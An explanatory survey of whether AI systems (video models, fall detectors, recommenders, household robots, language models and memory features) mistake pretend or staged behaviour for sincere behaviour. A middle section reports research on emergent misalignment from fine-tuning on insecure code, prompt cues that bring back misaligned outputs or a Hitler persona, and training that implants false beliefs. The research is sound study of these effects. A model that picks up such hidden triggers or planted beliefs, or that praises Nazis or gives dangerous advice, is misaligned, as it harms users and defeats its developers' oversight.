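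## Do video models, robots and recommenders mistake acted behavior for real?

Plan recognition programs usually start from a clean list of actions, such as "move two steps east". A system that takes video as input must first work out what the actions are. This is harder when someone is miming, because the objects that would normally identify the action are missing.

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIME, a benchmark that tests how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, can name mimed acts. A motion-capture system recorded two actors miming acts such as playing the violin and shooting a basketball. The researchers transferred the movements to animated characters so they could change the character, camera angle or background while keeping the movement the same. They used a recording only if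 at least two of three authors gave it the same name without seeing the intended one. This left 86 recordings of 47 kinds of act.

Sixty people and six models took the test. The multiple-choice version had four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. The table shows the scores of people and of the two models that did best with a blank background.

| Background | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
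|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.6% | 52.3% | 41.9% |
| Fits the act, such as a basketball court | 98.5% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| Misleading, such as a living room | 99.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% |

All six models scored higher when the background fit the action, and five scored lower when it was misleading. When a character mimed climbing in front of a concert hall, Gemini answered that the person was conducting an orchestra.

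Using the background is reasonable, since someone swinging their arms on a basketball court probably is playing basketball. But people who saw the same backgrounds went by the movement when the two disagreed. The models often got the movement itself wrong. When Gemini described a video with a blank background and then named the act in its own words, 54% of its descriptions were only partly right and 16% were completely wrong. In another 13% of cases, it described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it.

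MIME tests whether a model can name a mimed act, not whether it can tell that the act is mimed. The paper's example question, "What action is this person miming?", already states that the person is miming. If the father at the toy tea party appeared in the benchmark, "drinking tea" would be the right answer, but a robot that reached the same conclusion would fetch the water jug. MimeQA, another set of questions about mime videos, has a similar limitation. The grading instructions in *Human Behavior Atlas* (2025) accept invisible objects as correct if they are relevant to the question, so a model that treated them as real could still score well.

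The scores are also old, since Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini both date from 2024. Three worked examples raised GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score from 41.9% to 74.4%, though it got no better at naming acts in its own words. Models have improved so much since then that these results don't show whether those of late 2026 still fail to name mimes. In a related test, *CNSL-bench* (2026) found that multimodal models still understood Chinese sign language much less well than people. But signs have conventional meanings that a model has to learn, while a mime imitates the act itself, so a model could be poor at one and good at the other.

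### Pretending to close something

A more direct test would show a system real and pretend versions of the same act and ask which is which. The Something-Something dataset makes this possible. It contains over 220,000 short videos of simple acts with everyday objects, and 22 of its 174 categories are for pretend or failed acts, such as pretending to pick something up. According to *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), crowd workers received groups of similar acts to film, such as poking something and pretending to poke it. A program that only recognized the object couldn't tell which label was right.

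An act's result can help show whether the act was real or pretend. *Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) added labels for what is true before and after each act. If someone closes an object, it is open before and closed afterwards, but if they only pretend to close it, it stays open. The five-year-olds who seemed to judge snacks by whether food was missing used a similar rule. Both approaches can fail when the result is hidden, since an opaque cup looks the same after a real sip as after a pretend one.

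*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested four video encoders on 1,992 clips from the 22 pretend categories. An encoder turns a video into numbers that other programs can use. The encoders were left unchanged, and the same kind of small classifier was trained on each encoder's output to see how much useful information it contained.

Two of the encoders, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, were trained to predict abstract descriptions of missing parts of a video. They did better in almost every category than VideoMAEv2, which was trained to fill in the missing pixels. The gap was wider for acts where the only sign of pretending is a lack of contact, such as a hand that grasps nothing. So the output of some current encoders contains information about physical signs of pretending.

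However, this test used only pretend clips, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers mistook real acts for pretend ones. The five-year-olds also did well on pretend snacks, partly because they called many real ones pretend. In a separate analysis, Alrasheed and colleagues compared five real categories with five pretend ones, but only two of the pairs matched exactly. Another pair compared pouring into something with pretending to pour out of something. A program might tell those apart without recognizing the pretense.

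Some labels also combine pretending with failed attempts. "Pretending or trying and failing to twist something" was among the three hardest categories for all four encoders. Even a program that always applied this label correctly would not be distinguishing pretending from trying, a distinction three-year-olds made with the capped pen.

Crowd workers also filmed the clips to match assigned labels, so a worker who really closes a drawer may not care whether it is closed. An act therefore counts as "real" in this dataset if it has its usual result, such as a closed drawer, whether or not anyone wanted that result. The sweeping by the children who pretended to be maids and really swept the floor would count as real too. A robot could recognize some pretending by noticing that the usual result is missing, but it also has to work out what people want when the result does occur.

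### Staged falls and a clarinet

Fall detectors trained on acted falls can perform much worse outside staged recordings. Researchers can't ask frail older people to fall over, so they often film healthy younger adults falling on purpose. *OmniFall* (2025) took models trained on such films and tested them on falls "in the wild". It used the F1 score, which combines the share of falls a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. A model trained on one staged dataset scored 100 on falls from the same dataset and 58.8 on falls in the wild. With another dataset, the score dropped from 72.9 to 16.9.

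Training on staged data did measurable harm here, but the acting may not have caused all of it. Training on eight datasets together substantially improved results in the wild, even though every fall in them was staged, so lack of variety seems to have been a large part of the problem. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) argues that the acting matters too, because a strong young "stunt actor" falls without the muscle weakness or loss of sensation behind many real falls. That prediction is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect.

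Recognizing acted behavior can also cause problems for a model. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), a general-purpose model assessed low-resolution thermal video, some of which showed performers falling in a laboratory. The performers got up within seconds, as the procedure required, and the model judged several of the falls to be deliberate. This was correct, but the falls were standing in for accidents, so the researchers wanted the model to answer that someone had fallen. Training the model to do better on such clips could make it worse at telling an accident from someone lying down on purpose.

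A similar confusion outside the laboratory sent a Florida middle school into lockdown in December 2025, when ZeroEyes, a system that scans security video for guns, flagged a student's clarinet. News 6's *Why AI and a student with a clarinet* (2025) reports that the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers confirmed the threat before police rushed to the school. TechSpot reports that the principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of "pretending to have a weapon".

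ZeroEyes, a system that looks for guns, mistook a student's clarinet for one. This was only partly a mistake about pretending, because detecting a gun doesn't require inferring what the student wanted. The costume and pose probably made the mistake easier, including for the human reviewers. Like a passer-by who takes a film crew for bank robbers, the reviewers were watching a performance without knowing it was one.

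### Smiling on request

Emotion recognition has had trouble with staged data for much longer. *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012) explains that from the early 1990s, most researchers built systems to recognize posed expressions, which were easier to record and often highly exaggerated. The review says these systems recognized posed expressions well but could not be used in practice, so some researchers turned to spontaneous ones.

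Posed and spontaneous expressions differ in ways a program can measure. *Spontaneous vs. Posed smiles* (2016) reports that spontaneous smiles are smaller, last longer, and appear and fade more slowly than posed ones. Researchers have trained classifiers on such differences, and the review *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2020) cites similar work on genuine and posed pain. Mothers exaggerated their smiles during pretend snacks, so the size and timing of a smile might help a machine recognize play. But a system that learned happiness mainly from posed faces could treat an exaggerated smile as the best example of real happiness.

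Emotion datasets still contain enough posed faces that researchers look for them. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) used several rules of thumb to identify them. It counted a smile as posed if the corners of the mouth rose and the lips parted but the cheeks stayed down. It also counted any image of a recognizable actor in a film or television scene as posed, since actors exaggerate emotions so the audience will understand them, and took a plain background as a sign that the picture was staged.

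These rules can identify pictures that were probably staged, but not what the person felt. A bride who smiles for a wedding photographer is posing and may also be very happy. The difference between posed and spontaneous faces is well documented. It suggests that a home robot would take a polite smile as proof that someone loved their dinner, but this is a prediction, because the studies are about labeling expressions, not inferring what people want.

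### Chores for the camera

Companies that want to build household robots now pay people to film themselves doing chores. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang) describes Micro1, a California company whose contractors, about 4,000 people in 71 countries, send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Each contractor gets headgear for a camera, filming instructions and a list of tasks such as cooking, cleaning and pet care, and has to submit at least ten hours of video a week. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women across India who do similar work.

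Some of these people are hardly acting. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies*, a man who was to receive $80 for two hours of washing dishes and cleaning his kitchen said he needed to do the chores anyway. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) describes factory workers who wear cameras during their ordinary jobs. By contrast, Claru's job advertisement *Embodied AI Data Capture Associate* (2026) asks for people to record "scripted" activities at home or in a workspace, following a weekly schedule. Footage of someone washing a plate could look much the same whether the plate needed washing or the person was only following the schedule.

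Whether a demonstration is staged doesn't matter much if the robot only has to learn how to wash a plate. Yang reports that Nvidia added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to robot training and improved success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps. The robots could learn to roll a T-shirt from video of someone who had no need to roll it, like the worker who folds the same towels again and again.

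The footage is much poorer evidence of whether, when and for whom people want a task done. Micro1 expects its contractors to alternate between assignments, so someone who cooks every day and gardens once a month might film about the same amount of each. A learner that inferred preferences from how often tasks appear in the footage would overestimate how much this person cares about the garden.

The end of a clip can also be misleading. In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, the writer filmed themselves taking out the trash for an app that asked for a continuous video of removing the bag, tying it, putting in a new liner and throwing the trash out. The recording shut off automatically after about two minutes, before the writer had replaced the liner. A robot that took the clip as a complete record of what the writer wanted could infer that they meant to leave the trash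 can unlined. The app also told people to avoid filming faces, which protects privacy but removes the smiles and frowns that help toddlers tell pretending from trying.

Micro1 collects some information about preferences by encouraging contractors to record any chore they would want a robot to do. But a learner could use this information only if it had access to that instruction and could separate the clips people chose to make from the ones on their list.

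A robot might also learn a contractor's odd habits, or the extra-careful movements of someone who knows that a company will check the video. The results on staged falls make this worry more plausible, although they come from systems that recognize falls, not robots that do chores. Yang reports that another company, Objectways, can use only about half of the footage it receives, but doesn't explain what is wrong with the rest. For household robots, then, the measured result is improved skill, and the idea that a robot will mistake a paid assignment for a personal wish remains a prediction.

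### A thumbs-up for a song you hate

People can also put on an act for recommenders, which learn what songs, videos or products to suggest from what users click, like and skip. These systems are usually designed on the assumption that a user's response depends only on the item in front of them. But a user who knows that the system is learning might skip a song they enjoy to avoid hearing ten more like it.

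Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They built a music player and analyzed the behavior of 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, one group heard that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another heard that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. A third group got no such information. The player picked all the songs at random, so better recommendations couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

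People who thought that likes mattered more liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered more. After adjusting for behavior in the first session, the first group liked or disliked an average of 2.9 more songs than people who got no information, and the second group 3.0 fewer. Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, because nobody had mentioned likes to the group that heard about listening time. That group may still have understood that the buttons now counted for less, but responding to this is the kind of adjustment the experiment was designed to detect.

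Half of the participants were also told at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, while the others were told that the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have spent less time enjoying the music and more time giving the algorithm information.

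If people adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations, we might expect information about how it works to matter most to those who will receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. Perhaps many participants wanted the algorithm to understand them, whether or not they would benefit. If so, they were acting much like the people who walked over colored tiles to teach a partner which ones were safe.

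The researchers also asked participants whether they try to "talk" to algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47% of the answers clearly described doing so, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted to hear more punk. A recommender would be wrong to conclude that this person likes the song, but playing more punk would give them what they hoped for. Another respondent clicks "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy, and leaves videos playing when they walk out of the room, to keep the algorithm from pigeonholing them. Both people's records look like enjoyment, although the first was trying to show the recommender what they wanted and the second was trying to deceive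 it.

Researchers disagree about how often users act strategically. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users won't, and that those who do will mostly be cooperative, for instance by supporting artists they like. The music experiment suggests that people adapt readily when told what the algorithm tracks, but real platforms seldom explain this so clearly. In a survey of 100 users, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that a majority had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to change their own recommendations.

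Twenty of these users had also done it to change what other people see, and 16 of the 20 described promoting sources they liked or morally supported. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who followed and shared accounts partly to resist the suppression of marginalized groups. A recommender that treats such a share as a sign of personal taste misinterprets an action aimed at other people.

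Researchers have therefore measured the change in users' behavior, but the harm to recommendations is still mostly a prediction. Cen and colleagues' music player chose songs at random, so users had no recommender to mislead. Acting may even improve recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical example of someone who likes horror films and a few comedies, on a platform whose model doesn't allow for that combination. If they click on everything they enjoy, the platform concludes that they will click on anything and recommends films indiscriminately. If they avoid the comedies, the platform wrongly concludes that they like only horror, but its recommendations suit them better. This could cause problems later if the platform improved its model and the user, not knowing this, kept avoiding comedies.

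## Do language models learn from staged text as if it were sincere?

Written text can be a much richer demonstration than a thumbs-up. Developers use it to fine-tune language models by collecting example prompts with answers and adjusting the model until it gives those answers higher probability. The answers may not be sincere, since they can come from a novel, a role-play, a joke or a lesson in what not to do. A model that can write a villain's lines after training on a play has learned a skill. If it then treats its users as the villain would, it has also learned to copy performed behavior as if it were sincere.

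Fine-tuning only makes each next word in the training text more probable, with no separate step in which the model infers what the writer wanted. But whether a passage is a joke helps predict its words, so a model could learn to tell staged text from sincere text while learning to predict both.

### The same code, for a class

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

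*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing flawed examples for a secure coding course. The reasons and wording varied across requests.

Betley and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on the original dataset but not after training on either control. The teaching control matters most here because it kept the original answers and changed only the requests. The researchers' explanation was that a well-meaning assistant could have written insecure code for a class, so the model didn't need to become malicious to produce it. An inverse planner that considered teaching would make much the same inference.

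Models trained on the teaching version still learned to write insecure code, although the stated purpose changed what else they learned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that these models wrote it about as often as models trained on the original dataset.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found that training on the teaching version could still cause misalignment. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on it and asked eight open-ended questions, collecting 100 answers to each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, but when they added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% were. In the paper's example, a model gave a reasonable answer about gender roles without the note, but said that women belong in the kitchen when the note was added. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note,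 so the note alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

Understanding the insecure code as a lesson would not explain why GPT-4.1 gave a teacher sexist answers. The model may instead have learned to misbehave when a prompt resembles the training requests. Other results from Dubiński and colleagues support this. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code that had no teaching purpose. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string. This instruction acted as the same kind of cue, even though it gave no innocent reason for writing insecure code.

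Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how the two versions of the data would change a model during training. For each example, he calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's internal numbers. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were identical. So the request affects what the model learns from an answer. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before making the comparison, and if that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would make any two distinct groups look more opposed than they are. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model responded to the user's purpose or just to different words.

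### Asking for what you don't want

Inoculation prompting deliberately applies the idea behind the teaching control. Developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues used math answers that were both in Spanish and in all capitals, and tried to teach a model one habit without the other. The table gives how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed just one habit when the researchers later told it only to be helpful and concise.

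| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The instruction to use Spanish therefore kept Spanish from becoming a general habit. But the result depended on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%.

The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, including the insecure code. This almost eliminated the broad misbehavior, but the models still learned the narrow habits in the data.

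Machines wrote or rewrote much of the text in these experiments. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, also tried the method on text written by people. They trained a model on about 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Training with four of the five instructions they tried, including one asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less toxic than a comparison method that only asked for politeness at test time. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive, according to the language model that judged them.

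Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to learning from people, but it doesn't test staged behavior, because many of the people who wrote rude replies probably meant to be rude. The instruction falsely presented the rudeness as requested, but it still helped. The method can therefore limit what a model learns from a demonstration even when the instruction is wrong about whether the behavior was sincere.

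### Why would the instruction help?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. In standard training, the push toward each correct word is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model already gives that word. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, the gap is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.9, the gap is only 0.1, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

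If this is right, the better an instruction brings out a behavior before training, the better it should contain that behavior. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four tests. But in another of their experiments, the instructions reduced cheating on coding problems after training even though none of them had made the model cheat before it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often fail to bring out the bad behavior before training, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

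For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues also propose that the instruction explains away the apparent malice in the data, as the teaching purpose may have done. But the model may simply tie the behavior to the words of the instruction, and one of their side experiments supports this. They had a model with a stated love of owls produce lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding "You love owls" during training prevented the increase. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude.

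These explanations can all be partly true. The third predicts that the behavior can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction, which is the method's main weakness.

Dubiński and colleagues found this in a role-play test. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocuous questions in an unusual format, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Earlier work had shown that a model trained this way can take on Hitler's persona when a question uses that format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent.

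With the instruction present, the models adopted the Hitler persona close to 100% of the time. That might be acceptable, since the user had asked for an unexpected character. But some of the models also adopted it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so they had not learned to distinguish an instruction to play a part from an instruction not to.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar problem with an invented word that marked training data as quarantined. With an ordinary test prompt, the misalignment rate was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. Mentioning a simulation in the prompt, without using the invented word, raised the rates to 0.43 and 0.33. Prompts that negated the original instruction often brought the misaligned behavior back too. A model trained this way might behave worst when someone tells it a situation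 isn't real.

### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

A language model can learn a false claim as true even when its training documents are labeled as made up. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes a test by Mayne and colleagues, who trained models on about 10,000 machine-written documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had plain statements before and after it that none of this had happened, but the models still came to treat the claim as true.

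In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it applies the claim in related tasks, holds to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They trained a model on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested whether it would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Across 24 false claims, models trained this way usually applied what they had read, and mostly held to it even when told that their training had included something false. Belief was weaker for claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity.

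In Penman's own tests with Qwen3-8B, a small model, versions trained on labeled documents identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Versions trained without labels did so about 15% of the time, averaged across the paper's four sets of documents. The difference is probably noise, because the results for one set varied widely, but the labels clearly didn't help much. In contrast, the five-year-olds who learned about sprocks remembered on nearly every trial that it had been a game.

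Models readily treat a document labeled as fiction as fictional when it is in the prompt, so the problem arises when they learn the document through training. Penman suggests that the label may have little influence because it is much shorter than the document. Using a second network that changes the gradients during training, he raised the share of answers identifying the claims as fictional to roughly 91%. The model could therefore learn that the documents were fictional, but ordinary training on the labels didn't teach it.

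Labels also did little to stop models from learning bad behavior. Mayne and colleagues found that models trained on examples of misconduct marked as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as models trained on unmarked examples. A stated teaching purpose worked much better, possibly because a request for flawed code makes writing it the helpful thing to do. A "forbidden" label gives the assistant no innocent reason for its conduct, and arguably makes it look more defiant. No experiment here compares the two kinds of framing on the same data, so this explanation is a guess.

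### "My boss is a vampire"

Chat assistants that remember their users face a problem closer to goal inference, because they learn about people from what those people type. Suppose someone asks an assistant to play an innkeeper, then writes, "I'm a retired pirate, and the doctor says rum will kill me." An assistant that saved "user has been told to stop drinking" would make the same mistake as the robot with the water jug, and might bring up the user's health months later.

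In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people who donated their data. Users hadn't explicitly asked ChatGPT to save about 96% of the memories, judging by whether their messages contained words such as "remember" or "save". About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure.

In the study, 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written. Most were therefore not invented, but they could still have come from performances, since the pirate's drinking problem would also count as grounded in the chat. We can't use the figure to estimate how often this mistake occurs, because it doesn't separate out memories that came from role-play, jokes or people testing the system.

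Users do notice when a system misrepresents them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chats. People were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, in some cases because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Staged text is only one of many possible causes of such distortion.

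Designers of memory systems already expect this kind of error. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, has a written rule that "my boss is a vampire" must not become a fact about the boss. But its rules also treat plain statements such as "I have a cat" as strong candidates for memory, even if the user says them only once. The remark about the boss is easy to recognize as exaggeration because it can't be literally true. It is harder to catch the error when a user says "I have a cat" while playing a character, because the sentence is believable and only the surrounding game shows that it isn't about the user.

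*PreCoMem* (2026) includes imagined situations in its machine-written practice chats to test whether a memory system mistakes them for facts. The instructions for writing these situations require that "a careful reader can tell" that they are imagined. Real users need not make this clear. For example, someone who invents an illness to test a chatbot's medical advice may try hard to sound sincere, because the test would be spoiled if the chatbot knew the illness was invented.

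## How can a learner allow for the possibility of a performance?

An assistant that saves an invented illness as a fact has treated the user's words as a plain report, much as the robot at the tea party treated the father's sip as plain drinking. A learner doesn't have to assume one mode in advance. It can treat the mode as a second unknown and infer it together with the goal:

P(goal, mode | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal, mode) × P(goal) × P(mode)

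This version assumes that goal and mode are independent beforehand, so a thirsty father is as likely to play as one who isn't thirsty. The learner finds the probability of a goal by adding up the results for that goal across all the modes.

In the original example, the prior for thirst was 0.3, and the father made the drinking motion with probability 0.6 if he was thirsty and 0.02 if he wasn't, so the robot was 93% confident that he was thirsty. Suppose the robot now also considers that he might be pretending, with a prior of 0.1, and assumes that a pretender makes the motion with probability 0.3 whether or not he is thirsty. It then hears a playful slurp, which has probability 0.5 if he is pretending and 0.02 if he is really drinking.

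| Mode and goal | Before the sip | After the sip | After the slurp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing, thirsty | 27% | 79.2% | 17.5% |
| Doing, not thirsty | 63% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Pretending, thirsty | 3% | 4.4% | 24.3% |
| Pretending, not thirsty | 7% | 10.3% | 56.8% |

After the sip alone, the robot is 84% confident that he is thirsty, instead of 93%. The slurp raises the probability that he is pretending from 15% to 81% and lowers the probability that he is thirsty to 42%. If the robot became certain that he was pretending, the probability of thirst would return to the initial 30%, because a pretend sip is equally likely whether or not he is thirsty.

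An extra mode is not enough by itself. After three silent sips, the robot would be 99.6% confident that the drinker was thirsty, since each silent sip is about four times as likely from a thirsty drinker as from a pretender, who would slurp half the time. If he slurped all three times, the robot would be 99.9% confident that he was pretending, and its belief in thirst would settle at 30%. Context can help even more than a slurp. If the robot saw a toy tea set and started with a 90% prior on pretending, its belief in thirst would be 38% after one silent sip.

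These figures are invented, and a real learner would need a model of how people behave in each mode. The Boltzmann rule is one for doing, Ho and colleagues provide one for showing, and Chandra and colleagues provide one for performing. For pretending, the evidence is mostly signs, such as the mothers' smiles and sound effects.

Some research supports adding more kinds of behavior to inverse planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allowed for people who have mistaken goals, make bad plans or slip up in carrying them out. Its model explained people's judgments better than the alternatives in both a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task. But someone who makes a mistake is still sincerely trying. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) suggests that robots could start from models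 that also infer whether a partner means to be informative. A richer model doesn't guarantee better inferences, though. Milli and Dragan's mixed model predicted people's demonstrations better but didn't help the robot infer their goals.

### Bring water or ask?

The robot still has to choose what to do. Suppose that bringing water to someone who wants it is worth 1, bringing it to someone who doesn't is worth −0.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first subtracts 0.1, but the robot gets an honest answer and brings water only if the father wants it.

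| What the robot knows | Belief in thirst | Bring water | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sipped, and the robot ignores pretending | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| He sipped, and might be pretending | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| He sipped and slurped | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| He is certainly pretending | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Asking is the best choice when the probability of thirst is between 10% and 80%. Bringing water is therefore still the best choice based on the sip alone, though only just, but asking is better once the slurp is taken into account.

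The assumption that the father answers honestly is important. If the robot asks "Would you like some more?", he may say yes for his daughter's benefit. If he always says yes while pretending, the robot learns almost nothing from the answer, and asking is worth only about 0.03, less than bringing the water without asking. The robot would do better to ask whether he wants real water, even if this interrupts the game.

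The opposite error is to mistake a real request for play. After the slurp, a robot that picked the most likely mode would decide this was a game and do nothing. It would leave a thirsty man without water 42% of the time, partly because he might really be drinking and partly because people who pretend can also be thirsty. This robot would have missed the older Koko's request, and five-year-olds often made the same error with real snacks.

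The right level of caution depends on what is at stake. Someone who clutches their throat and staggers might be clowning or choking. If ignoring a person who is choking is 100 times as bad as interrupting a joke, a robot should step in whenever the chance of real choking is above about 1%, even if it is almost sure that the person is joking.

### When any behavior fits any goal

The cup example works because the robot considers only two modes and knows what to expect from each. If the mode can be anything, behavior no longer reveals the goal.

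Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for people who may be irrational in unknown ways. They call any rule that turns a reward function into behavior a "planner", so a mode can be thought of as a kind of planner. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is.

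A learner can't rule out such explanations just by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the person might want nothing and just happen to behave this way, want to take exactly the actions they take, or hate all those actions and always choose what they hate most.

These explanations are simple because any explanation that fully predicts the father's behavior also describes it. An absurd explanation can reuse that description and add only a few words, such as "and this is all he wants". The learner also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of someone's goals from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes.

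This second problem resembles deception. Suppose, in the cup example, that some people raise a cup with probability 0.6 when they are not thirsty and 0.02 when they are, the reverse of an ordinary drinker. If the robot thinks the father is equally likely to be either kind of person, its belief that he is thirsty stays at 30% however many sips it sees. If it gives the contrary kind a prior of 10%, its belief rises to 75% after one sip but never exceeds about 79%, because a thirsty ordinary drinker and a contrary one who isn't thirsty are equally likely to keep sipping.

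Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't get from observation alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Their argument that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is informal, and their results depend on using a reasonable language to measure simplicity. But the main problem remains even without the simplicity argument. A robot with a short list of modes avoids this problem only because its designers have already made some of the necessary assumptions.

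Even a learner that knows the mode may not be able to identify the reward function, because different rewards can produce the same behavior, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. If we ignore discounting, for example, giving a person five extra points for entering the kitchen and taking five away for leaving doesn't change the best way to run an errand that ends outside it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the learner scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward reproduces the father's behavior perfectly, including the slurping, but it doesn't explain why he slurps and could give wrong predictions in a new situation.

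Small errors in the assumed link between goals and behavior can matter too. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the three most common models of this link, including Boltzmann rationality. They found that a slightly wrong discount factor, for example, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a home robot would go wrong. But mistaking pretending for doing isn't a slight error, so there is little reason to expect the standard models to handle it.

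### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot could instead look for signs that none of its explanations fit the behavior. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers both what the person wants and how closely their behavior follows any goal it knows. If the behavior doesn't follow any of these goals closely, the robot learns little from the demonstration.

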